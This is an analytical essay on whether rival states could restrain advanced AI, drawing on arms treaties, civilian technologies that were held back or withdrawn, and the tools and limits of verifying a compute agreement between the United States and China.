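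The 98 states could write a treaty without the major powers, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did in 1997. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, but more than 160 countries joined, and members destroyed tens of millions of stored mines. In 2025, Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared an attack by Russia and wanted mines to defend their borders. A ban can do a lot of good without every major power, but members that feel threatened by an outsider may not stay in it.

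### What the successful cases share

| Weapon | Value to the parties | Means of checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas projectiles, 1899 | Unknown | None | Failed in 1914–15 |
| Battleships, 1922 | High, but each navy kept a share | Ships easy to count, no inspections | Held until Japan left, effective at the end of 1936 |
| Nuclear weapons, states without them | High for some, lower with an ally's protection | Inspections, at first only of declared sites | Nine nuclear-armed states today |
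| Biological weapons, 1972 | Low for the United States | None | Vast secret Soviet programme |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Low for nuclear powers | Inspections of stocks and industry | Declared stocks destroyed, some secret stocks and use |
| US and Russian nuclear forces, 1972–2026 | Very high, but each kept enough to deter | Satellites, later inspections too | Deep cuts, then no limits |
| Iran's nuclear programme, 2015 | High as an option | Intensive inspections | Iran kept the main limits until after the US withdrawal |
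| Autonomous weapons, 2026 | High and rising | None yet | Drafting due in 2027–28 |

States have been most willing to give up weapons that added little to what they already had. Nuclear powers could do without biological and chemical weapons because they had a more reliable way to deter an attack. For most uses of advanced AI, the nearest substitute is less capable AI. MIRI's draft treaty relies on this substitute by leaving existing models and many specialised systems in use. That might satisfy hospitals and businesses, but not a general who believed that only a more capable system could defeat the enemy's.

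Compliance was easiest to check when the weapon was large and had no civilian use, as with battleships. Biological weapons were harder to check because a laboratory growing bacteria for weapons can look much like one making vaccines. AI falls between these cases because satellites can detect a large data centre but can't show what it is computing.

Arms limits were also easier to negotiate when few countries could build the weapon. Five naval powers negotiated in Washington, and two governments were enough for the main nuclear treaties until China's arsenal grew. The small number of advanced chip makers would help an AI agreement in the same way, as long as a dangerous system needs large numbers of chips. An agreement on autonomous drones would lack this advantage because far more countries can build them.

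Protection by a stronger ally did much to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, but it cannot work for the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, because no country is strong enough to protect them from each other. They could still offer smaller allies protection from attack, or a share of the benefits of AI, if those allies agreed not to train the most powerful systems.

These conditions overlap, and eight cases are too few to show how much each one matters. Maas concludes that AI lacks many of the features that made past bans possible. He adds that states have more easily abandoned projects unilaterally when success was distant and uncertain and the work produced nothing useful along the way. AI companies sell each new model, so a developer that stops gives up income as well as a future advantage. Maas is more hopeful about the record as a whole, partly because failed treaties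 are easier to remember than weapons that nobody built.

### Has any rival given up a decisive weapon?

In none of these cases did rivals jointly give up a weapon that both believed would let its owner dictate terms to the other. The naval powers kept their battleships in agreed proportions. The United States and Russia each kept enough warheads to destroy the other, and their treaties preserved a stalemate that neither expected to break. South Korea and Taiwan gave up trying to build nuclear weapons that might have been decisive for their survival, but only because they could rely on another country's.

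Governments did discuss giving up a weapon of that kind in 1946. The United States proposed an international authority to control atomic energy and offered to surrender its bombs once controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first. Robichaud quotes Andrei Gromyko, a Soviet representative in the talks and later foreign minister. Some 40 years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up building a bomb, and he thought Stalin understood that President Harry Truman would not give up his. If Gromyko was right, both governments saw a prisoner's dilemma, and better inspections alone would not have saved the plan.

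In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each gave up the right to build a nationwide defence against missiles. A working defence could have been decisive, since its owner could have attacked without fearing retaliation. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had rejected limits on defences, saying that defences saved lives. Within five years his government had accepted the American argument that each side would answer a new defence by building more missiles.

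The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States left it in 2002. But both sides doubted that missile defences would work, because an extra missile cost less than the means to shoot it down. They gave up a decisive advantage while the chance of gaining it was still remote. The United States is now planning Golden Dome, a missile shield partly based in space. The Federation of American Scientists considers it incompatible with both sides accepting, as they once did, that each could destroy the other.

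If American and Chinese leaders see superintelligence as American and Soviet leaders once saw missile defence, as an uncertain advantage that would provoke a dangerous response, they have a precedent for limiting it. That precedent will become less useful as the advantage comes to look more certain. If they instead expect superintelligence to escape its makers' control, it would not be a decisive weapon for anyone, and biological weapons would be the closer comparison. An army that releases a contagious disease may also lose control of it, yet the Soviet Union secretly built such weapons while party to a treaty that banned them.

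## Civilian technologies held back or withdrawn, and how to read the record

Most of the weapons that rival states have given up were ones they could do without. Civilian technologies offer evidence on whether societies will also give up money, convenience or better health to avoid a danger. This matters for AI because developers sell the same models to businesses and armed forces.

### The AI Impacts project

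The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* at AI Impacts, where Katja Grace works, collects cases in which somebody had reason to expect substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not have affected them directly. A company that drops a product because it would lose money on it does not count.

Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, investigated solar geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which doctors test a vaccine by deliberately infecting volunteers. The organization's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of what people gave up in each case.

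| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value forgone |
|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | International organisations and large countries | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Vaccine challenge trials | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in the COVID-19 pandemic |

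Heninger's colleague Rick Korzekwa drew lessons from these cases in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* He thinks social norms were powerful, especially where regulators could enforce them. A drug company that broke the rules by infecting volunteers would have lost its standing in medicine and might not have survived. Regulators also had more incentive to block than to approve, because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something good.

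Public opinion also mattered, but it was hard to predict or steer. Many people concluded from Chernobyl that no reactor was acceptable, when they could have demanded safer ones instead. Opponents still cite such disasters decades later. Korzekwa is not sure how much the disasters changed people's minds and how much they only gave existing opponents a good example.

Korzekwa's most serious doubt is that a technology can be worth trillions of dollars to humanity without tempting anyone in particular. Approving COVID-19 vaccines sooner would have saved many lives, but Pfizer might not have earned much more from them. He cannot tell whether the temptation in these cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. AI developers charge their users directly, so he expects them to capture more of the value than the builders of nuclear plants could.

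### Solar geoengineering

The most discussed form of solar geoengineering would use aircraft or balloons to release particles into the stratosphere. These would cool the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, as particles from the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo did. Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) estimates that this would cost $1–10 billion a year and bring a large country a net gain of around $10 billion a year. Many governments could afford it, but none has tried.

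Scientists first held back the idea of geoengineering by not writing about it. Until 2006, journals published only one or two papers on it a year. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate who studied the atmosphere, broke the taboo, and by 2009 there were more than 50 a year.

Opponents then concentrated on outdoor experiments. A British team gave up its plan to test a balloon. According to Physics World, some of the team worried that a related patent would let opponents accuse them of seeking a profit. In 2021 a Harvard team planned a test flight over northern Sweden as a step towards releasing a small quantity of particles. The Harvard Crimson reports that the team halted the flight after the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of the region, objected. Shaw and Stock, in *An Update on SCoPEx*, later announced that Harvard's lead researcher had dropped the experiment altogether.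 Korzekwa points out that opponents say nobody has shown geoengineering is safe, but that this is partly because they blocked the research.

This restraint is now weakening. The start-up Stardust has raised $75 million to develop its own particles and hopes to sell to governments (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). Another company, Make Sunsets, already launches balloons carrying sulphur dioxide. It told the US Environmental Protection Agency that it had released about 0.1 tons, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*, whereas Pinatubo released more than 15 million. A British government agency is spending £56.8 million on 21 research projects (O'Callaghan, 2026, *'It's extremely controversial'*). In October 2026 more than 250 people attended a summit on the subject in Iceland. *Geoengineering's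 Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (Heatmap News, 2026) describes it as a hesitant coming-out party for the field.

The University of Houston Law Center's *New UH Law Center Report Offers Safe Permitting Model* (2026) counts 133 bills against geoengineering, weather modification or both in 38 American states since 2023. Tennessee, Florida and Louisiana have enacted bans. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research* blames much of this legislation on conspiracy theories, so a society can also restrain a technology for bad reasons.

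Heninger's estimate of the value forgone assumes that geoengineering would work and that its risks are much smaller than those of unchecked warming. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), from the US Congress's auditors at GAO, describes the effects as highly uncertain and the equipment for large-scale use as immature. If the auditors are right, governments have held off partly because the technology is not ready. A country that waits also does not fall behind its rivals, because particles in the stratosphere would cool them too. Geoengineering therefore shows that scientists and campaigners can delay a field for decades, but it is weak evidence about competition between states.

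### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

In 1971 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 other researchers had found a fairly easy way to splice foreign genes into bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA.

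In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. These included giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and inserting DNA from animal viruses. No law backed the request, but no violation is known.

About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that increased with the risk. For riskier experiments, researchers would use sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The group advised against doing a few experiments at all. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the advice into rules for the research it funded. It relaxed the rules over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. From 1982, diabetics could buy insulin made by engineered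 bacteria.

The pause lasted about seven months, but it gave scientists time to agree on precautions before the work spread. It also had a planned end, which many proposals to pause AI lack. The scientists had several advantages over AI developers. There were few of them, many knew one another, and hardly any had investors waiting for a product. Most also depended on public grants, which the government could withdraw from anyone who broke the rules.

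The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. The secret Soviet programme later used genetic engineering to make germs resistant to antibiotics, so the scientists' caution did not restrain a government that wanted the technique for war.

### Human cloning and gene-edited babies

In 1997 Scottish researchers announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, after 277 attempts. Dozens of countries soon banned cloning people. The United Nations tried to write a treaty against it, but governments disagreed over whether to also ban cloning embryos for research, and in 2005 they settled for a non-binding declaration. Chinese researchers cloned monkeys in 2018, which suggests that cloning a person may be possible, but nobody has shown that they have done it.

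The temptation to clone humans was probably small. Infertile couples have safer ways to have children, and a government that wanted cloned soldiers would have to wait about 18 years for them to grow up. Editing an embryo's genes is more attractive because it could prevent inherited disease, and the children would pass the change on to their descendants. But most couples at risk can instead have doctors screen their embryos and implant a healthy one, which has made it much easier for governments to forbid editing.

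At a summit in 2015, scientists from several countries, including China, declared that it would be irresponsible to create edited babies before researchers had settled the safety questions and society had broadly agreed to it. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the CCR5 gene in twin girls to protect them from HIV. Their father had the virus, but doctors already had a reliable way to keep it from passing to the children. He Jiankui had also used a forged ethics approval. Several American scientists had known about his plans, but none had made them public.

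More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned the experiment within days. His university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan. By then a third edited child had been born. China later made implanting edited or cloned embryos a specific crime. A Russian biologist had said he would edit embryos next, but he did not go ahead after his government called it premature.

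China punished the scientist who created the first gene-edited babies, which counts against the common claim that China will always put technological leadership ahead of restraint. But this is limited evidence, because edited babies gave China no military or economic advantage. Pressure to allow research is also growing elsewhere. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive announced about $30 million in funding to study whether embryo editing could be safe.

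As far as anyone knows, the norm has failed once, affecting three children. A similar record might not be good enough for AI. Korzekwa observes that most past risks grew with the amount of technology in use, so two nuclear plants were about twice as worrying as one. But if a single AI system could endanger everyone, one determined team could make a ban fail completely by breaking it.

### Nuclear power

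Countries with similar economies have made opposite choices about nuclear power. Heninger's nuclear power study, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), reports that France gets about 70 percent of its electricity from reactors. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after Chernobyl, and Italy had closed all four of its plants by 1990. A later government planned new ones, but 94 percent of voters rejected them in a referendum shortly after the 2011 Fukushima accident.

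The United States never decided to stop building nuclear reactors, but regulators tightened safety rules, sometimes while reactors were under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. American companies started no reactors between 1978 and 2013 that they later finished. Heninger is uncertain whether activists intended this result or regulators simply had no reason to care about new plants. Restraint was only part of the cause. Demand for electricity also grew much more slowly after 1973 than power companies had expected, so they cancelled many orders.

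Slower construction also kept American nuclear plants expensive. Builders of most technologies become more efficient with practice, but American nuclear engineers got little of it.

Germany's decision was more deliberate. After Fukushima, Angela Merkel's government set a date for closing every reactor, and the last ones shut in April 2023. Heninger cites an estimate that closing half of them cost $1.6 billion a year in extra operating costs and $1.8 billion a year in damage from carbon emissions, and caused 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. The estimated benefit from avoiding nuclear waste and accident risks was about $0.2 billion a year.

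Germans accepted these losses while neighbouring France kept its reactors, so this was unilateral restraint. But the operating cost was well under 0.1 percent of Germany's economy, too little to affect its security. The German case is therefore consistent with the view that competition forces states to adopt decisive technologies.

In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger uses nuclear power to answer another worry, that only a global police state could halt AI for long. Ordinary regulators, he notes, stalled one of the most promising industries of the 1970s for about 45 years while the rest of the economy kept growing. He adds that innovation usually depends on a few cities with unusual concentrations of skill and money, so an industry suppressed in one country does not simply move to another. Even countries that still build reactors use designs from before 1970.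 This is reassuring about regulating a technology with one main centre, but AI already has a second in China, which could continue if the American one closed.

### Withdrawing the chemicals that destroyed ozone

The best example of withdrawing a technology already in use is that of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring.

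In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, but they later tightened the treaty several times. Rich countries stopped nearly all CFC production by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010. The treaty's members have eliminated about 99 percent of the ozone-destroying substances it covers. UN scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

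Substitutes made it much easier to give up CFCs. People could keep their refrigerators and buy new ones that used a different chemical. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had fought regulation for years, but it supported an international limit from 1986 and promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs. It could expect to sell the replacements, which cost more. Some were not ready when governments signed the treaty, but firm deadlines gave companies a reason to develop them. One group of substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those too.

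The treaty also gave countries economic reasons to join. Members stopped trading CFCs with non-members and later stopped importing products that contained them. A country that stayed out would lose its supply if it had no factories of its own, or its customers if it did. Poorer countries received ten extra years to comply and money from a common fund to pay for switching. China and India joined only after governments had agreed to create the fund. Every UN member eventually joined.

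The United States had another reason to act. Its officials calculated that cutting CFCs would prevent so many skin cancers that the policy would pay for itself even if no other country followed. The country did better by holding back whatever others did, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma. The trade penalties mattered most for countries that would otherwise have left the cuts to others.

Some producers cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted. The scientists found the cheating in air samples taken far from the factories, but nobody can detect a forbidden AI training run this way.

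A state that keeps a technology because its people depend on it may give it up if they can get the same benefit another way. Less capable AI could be an adequate substitute for most businesses, though not for most armies. An AI treaty could copy the trade penalty by denying chips to countries outside it. This would put much more pressure on countries that import their chips than on a country that makes its own.

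### Japan's partial return to nuclear power

Japan had 54 reactors before the Fukushima accident. After it, the other plants shut down one by one for inspections, and local opposition and new safety checks kept them closed. By May 2012 none was running. Power companies burned more imported gas, coal and oil instead. In 2011 Japan recorded its first annual trade deficit in more than 30 years, partly because of fuel costs.

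Shinzo Abe's government wanted to restart Japan's reactors, and the first to pass new safety standards restarted in 2015. By the end of 2024, 14 were back in operation. The owners have permanently closed many of the others, so Japan has only partly returned to nuclear power.

Substitutes for nuclear power were immediately available but expensive, and Japan had to import them. Japan had also kept most of its closed plants intact. Germany has been dismantling its reactors, which makes a return to nuclear power much harder. In this respect, idle data centres would be more like Japan's reactors than Germany's.

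### Do historians undercount restraint?

In a Verfassungsblog essay, Matthijs Maas argues that people overlook most cases of restraint because they forget technologies that were never built. He lists many examples. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, wanted to build a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned weapons meant to spread radioactive dust. The Soviet Union also dropped plans for an early computer network like the internet. Secret projects may have left no public record.

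Maas adds that people misread the cases they do know about. When a state gives up a technology because of the risk, later writers often assume the technology could never have worked, and conclude that the state would have raced to build it if it had seen any chance of success. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, though he says many need much more investigation.

The opposing view is that such lists consist largely of technologies that were useless, too expensive or obsolete. Nuclear-powered aircraft needed heavy shielding to protect their crews, and long-range missiles could do the same job. Maas also lists an American project to put half a billion copper needles into orbit for radio communications, but the United States did launch needles in 1963, then lost interest because communications satellites worked better. Maas accepts that some governments stopped because a project looked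 unworkable or redundant, but finds that treaties, public pressure or real concern about risk played a part in a few other cases.

The length of his list does not necessarily make it better evidence, because several of the examples do not involve a decision to hold back. Weavers did without the flying shuttle for thousands of years because nobody had thought of it. For centuries, English investors avoided mechanical sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. The list also includes Tokugawa Japan's ban on guns, which was never complete.

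### The electric car

The early electric car shows how hard it can be to establish why a technology lost. In 1900 petrol cars made up about a fifth of American production, and the rest were electric or steam. Within about a decade petrol cars dominated. Maas attributes the electric car's decline to culture, arguing that buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. A sceptic would blame the batteries, which stored far less energy for their weight than modern ones.

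Two economic historians found a different explanation in data on more than 36,000 American car models from 1895 to 1942. In Scientific American's *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*, they report that electric cars cost more than petrol cars, but not after adjusting for performance. By the 1910s the average electric car could travel about 90 miles on a charge. The main obstacle was that most places outside cities had no electricity for charging. By the time the grid reached them, manufacturers had committed to petrol.

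*The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption* (Taalbi and Nielsen, 2021) also simulates what would have happened if the grid had spread earlier. According to the summary in *Infrastructure killed the electric car* (Bakker, 2021), electric cars might have taken 68 to 79 percent of the market if electricity had been available 20 years sooner. This is only a simulation, but it suggests that the sceptic is wrong to assume the losing technology must have been inferior.

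The electric car disappeared for decades because thousands of buyers and manufacturers made separate choices that suited the roads and power lines they had. No government or community rejected it as dangerous, so it is not a case of restraint. The disappearance of a workable technology is some evidence that adoption is not inevitable, but it gives little guidance to anyone who wants to stop a technology on purpose.

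### Testing the record more fairly

Maas is probably right that many abandoned projects have been forgotten. But researchers who look for restraint can also make it seem more common than it is. AI Impacts found its cases by searching for technologies that people seemed to have resisted. This is a sensible way to learn how restraint works, but it cannot show how often restraint succeeds, because it leaves out technologies that people feared but built anyway.

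A fairer test would list the technologies that people considered both promising and dangerous at some date, and follow all of them. Bill Joy's 2000 essay provides a very small list of this kind. Developers have kept working on the intelligent machines he feared. Genetic engineering is now routine in crops and medicine, but heritable changes to people remain almost universally off limits. Nobody has built the self-copying nanotechnology that worried him, but that may be because it isn't technically possible. On this list, restraint has clearly worked only for heritable changes to people.

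### Features that have helped restraint

Maas names three features that seem to have helped states hold back technologies unilaterally. The first is a distant payoff with no profits along the way. The second is control of the whole technology by one institution, which could then end it with a single decision. The third is public aversion, which made that decision easier. He wrote in 2022 that all three were absent or weaker in AI.

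Central control looks even less likely now that several developers in two rival countries are close to the frontier. Heninger is more hopeful, because governments could control the few companies that make the most advanced chips. He also expects methods to improve much more slowly during a long pause, as money and talent move to other industries.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* was not persuaded by the comparison with nuclear power. The commenter argued that reactors took many years to build, while a company can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps recover its costs a few years later, so politicians would find it harder to give up the benefits of AI than those of nuclear power.

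The Pew survey in which most Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly suggests that public aversion has grown since Maas wrote. The same commenter thought that support for strict rules might depend on the kinds of AI accidents that happened over the next few years. The attack on Hugging Face has not led to anything like Italy's vote against nuclear power after Chernobyl.

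## Could a rival cheat without being caught?

Nobody can tell from outside what a data centre is computing, whereas anyone could check whether Italy's and Germany's reactors were running after those countries gave up nuclear power. Before relying on an AI agreement, each side would want to know that the other had no undeclared data centres and was using its declared ones only for permitted work.

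### Why verification starts with compute

People can copy a trained model or a new method and hide it on a few disks. Chips are easier to track because they are expensive physical objects that few companies make. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander names Nvidia and Huawei as designers, and TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China as manufacturers.

Frontier training also takes many chips in one place. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, contained $7 billion of hardware and needed about 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 households use. The leading machines' power needs were doubling every year. A site like this needs its own substations and cooling equipment, which are visible in satellite images.

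Ordinary devices are a poor substitute for AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful training run spread over separate locations reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, more than any government could recruit in secret. It does raise concerns about what happens if production of consumer devices roughly doubles, which at current growth rates would be in the mid-2030s.

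Developers are getting better at making several data centres work as one, so looking for a single giant building will become less reliable. Most proposals therefore rely on tracking the chips.

### The tools that exist and those still to be built

Governments would first need to know who owns which chips, and no international registry exists. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates what the big American cloud companies, xAI and Chinese customers own, but does not track individual chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gave such a wide range for China's computing power that it urged the US government to identify cloud companies' customers.

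Some of the records a registry would need already exist. According to Alexander, the Trump administration introduced rules in January 2026 that require chip makers to verify their customers' identity and certify how securely those customers keep the chips. Nvidia has also developed software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communications. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk reports that a bill in the US Senate, the Chip Security Act, would require location checks on export-controlled chips. These checks depend on a secret key inside each chip, so their reliability is limited by how well that key is protected.

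Inspectors could then count the chips at each declared site, as arms inspectors count missiles. They would need access more than new technology, and neither China nor the United States has granted it. Counting can reveal a shortfall. According to press reports collected in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The count did not show where the rest had gone.

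The hardest task is to check what a data centre is running without exposing its owner's secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting devices on every wire between the data centre and the outside world. For each piece of data that passes, they would record a hash, a short code that changes if the data changes. An auditor could later pick a hash and demand the original data, which a secure facility would check against the rules without showing it to the auditor. A gateway would remove any signals hidden in the traffic. The aim is to stop the owner from sending the results of undeclared work out through those wires.

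*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from MIRI, describes a system that could distinguish AI training from inference. It would record which chips did each piece of work and when, and repeat some of the work on several independent trusted computers to see whether the results matched. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, objected that this suits inference better than training. Each step of training depends on the steps before it, so an inspector can't repeat a random sample with little computation. Even without cheating, repeated runs may give slightly different results. If a system checked a million samples a day and wrongly flagged one in 100,000, inspectors would have to resolve ten false alarms every day, any of which could start a diplomatic dispute.

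| Tool | What it can show | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and customer records | Where chips went | Companies and some governments hold partial records, but no shared registry exists |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Nvidia has software, and use is not universal |
| Satellites and power data | Large data centres | Available, but cannot show what a site computes |
| On-site counts | Whether declared chips are there | Feasible, but the rivals have not agreed on access |
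| Monitoring of work | Whether a site does only permitted work | Designs and early prototypes |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden projects and banned research | Possible now, but dependent on people's freedom to talk |

Alexander thinks the monitoring technology in Plan A could be ready in one to two years. But the newsletter writer Dave Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, by Plan A's own assessment, many essential systems do not exist, and core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is not on track. One to two years may still be realistic if governments pay for a crash programme, but they have not begun one.

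Friedman also rejects the claim that such a system would be "trustless". Each country would still have to trust the other's initial declarations, the monitoring equipment and the people who judge the evidence. He is right, but nuclear inspections required the same kind of trust and were still useful. The MIRI draft's separate American and Chinese inspections would reduce the trust needed.

Some kinds of AI may be impossible to check with any of these tools. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, considers some agreements workable but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile devices that use AI, particularly weapons. An agreement could far more easily cover the data centre where a drone's software is trained than the drone itself.

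### Plan A's estimate of 98.5 percent

Plan A estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5 percent of existing AI chips. Alexander explains that most are in data centres too large to hide, and that investigators could trace most of the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

The estimate comes from an untested model of how many chips China could divert. A commenter on *Additional Research for Plan A* quotes the main result. If China made a competent effort starting a year before the deal, and the United States carried out its side of Plan A well, China could acquire 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence. The team behind the estimate is 80 percent confident in that range, and hiding 1.5 percent would fall just above it. In the branch of the story in which China cheats, the assumed amount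 is much smaller, equivalent to about 500,000 H100s out of 200 million, or 0.25 percent. Members of the team had different intuitions about secret projects, and they say they are still very uncertain.

Alexander writes that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5 percent of China's chips under audit, but the estimate does not support this, because the remaining 1.5 percent is a share of the world's compute. Plan A gives China 8 percent of the world's compute before the deal, so 1.5 percent of the world's total would be almost a fifth of what China has. A gap that size should be easier to notice if the Americans know how much China had to begin with, but ChinaTalk's wide range for that figure suggests that they may not.

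Chip smuggling gives a rough idea of how much cheating can go undetected. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. This was about 3 percent of the world's AI compute and a third of China's. The true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million, which would be about 7 percent of the world's total at the high end. Indictments and press investigations accounted for nearly 300,000, so more than half of the smuggling in the central estimate had not been publicly documented.

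The comparison is somewhat unfair to Plan A. Export controls are meant to stop chips at the border, and nobody was counting chips inside China, where selling them is legal. Many of the buyers were ordinary businesses that would presumably declare their chips if the Chinese government told them to. But Plan A has to work against a government that is trying to cheat, and that government could help hide chips, which smugglers had to do without its help. Until someone runs a trial count, 3 percent seems a more prudent assumption than 1.5 percent.

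### How better methods help a small project

Finding most of the chips is enough only while the missing ones are too few to be dangerous, and better methods steadily reduce the number a project needs. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with an interval of five to 14 months. RAND notes that the estimate covers models from 2012 to 2023. Halving every eight months is about the same as the threefold yearly gain behind the MIRI draft's limits on research.

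Suppose an agreement freezes the frontier, and a secret project has 1.5 percent of the compute that the frontier had. To catch up, the project must become about 67 times as efficient, which means halving the compute it needs just over six times. If each halving takes eight months, catching up takes about 48 months. In general, the catch-up time is the halving time multiplied by log₂(1/share), where share is the project's compute as a fraction of the frontier's.

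| Secret project's share of frontier compute | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 months | 27 months | 47 months |
| 1.5% | 30 months | 48 months | 85 months |
| 1% | 33 months | 53 months | 93 months |

Reducing the share of chips a cheat hides from 10 percent to 1 percent would take an enormous inspection effort, but would give the cheat's rivals only 27 more months at the central rate.

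The calculation assumes that a state trains a new model from scratch. A state that kept a copy of an existing frontier model would have that model's abilities from the first day. For such a state, the table shows roughly when it could repeat the last frontier training run and begin to go beyond it.

A project with 1.5 percent of the world's chips is less far behind the largest developer than it sounds, because no company has all of them. In a comment on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the Plan A team estimates that a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. At the eight-month rate, it would catch up in about 39 months.

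### Is eight months still the right figure?

Newer research has made the rate less certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places many models on a common scale and finds that capability at a fixed amount of training compute rose by a median of about 0.4 units a year. This shows that methods were still improving, but converting it into a halving time also requires knowing how many units a given increase in compute adds.

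*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) questions whether algorithms improve at a steady rate. It attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help more as training runs get larger. Developers were increasing their compute about fourfold a year, so some of the progress that seemed to come from a steady flow of new ideas may have come from larger runs.

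This would help inspectors, because a project with few chips would benefit less from the same discoveries. But the secret projects in Plan A are small only by the standards of 2029. According to the commenter on *Additional Research for Plan A*, the paper's median estimate is the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. That is about twice what xAI had at the end of 2025, when it was one of the leading American developers. A project that size could use nearly all the methods that developers use today.

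In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This estimate measures what users pay to run finished models, so it shouldn't be used to calculate how fast a secret project could catch up. Using it would give a much shorter halving time, just over three months, and a project with 1.5 percent of the compute would catch up in about 20 months. But prices also fall when chips get cheaper, when companies accept lower profits, and when developers train a small model on the answers of a large one. A secret project would still have to train the large model, and it couldn't buy the cheaper chips if inspectors track new ones. The price of running models matters once a state has a dangerous model, because it determines how many copies the state's hidden chips could run.

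### Why Plan A's authors expect more than a decade

Plan A calculates that a project with the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than ten years to produce runaway self-improvement and a decisive advantage. A reader of *AI 2040* asked why this would take so long when the open companies were about a year from finishing it. An author replied that compute drives progress and a secret project would have very little of it. Researchers need chips to test new ideas as well as to train the final model, so the project would also make discoveries more slowly.

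This is a good objection to the simple calculation, which assumes that the project's methods improve as fast as the whole industry's did. But the project doesn't have to make its own discoveries if it can read everyone else's, and under Plan A companies must publish nearly all their research. The plan is therefore for most legal progress to come from adding compute, while regulators hold back new methods. According to another comment on *AI 2040*, one of its authors has accepted that openness alone would not slow research enough, so most of the slowdown must come from regulation.

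The halving time would have to lengthen from eight months to about 20 for a project with 1.5 percent of the compute to need ten years just to catch up. One critic in the same discussion doubts that regulators could slow progress in methods more than twofold. A twofold slowdown would give a halving time of 16 months and a catch-up time of about eight years.

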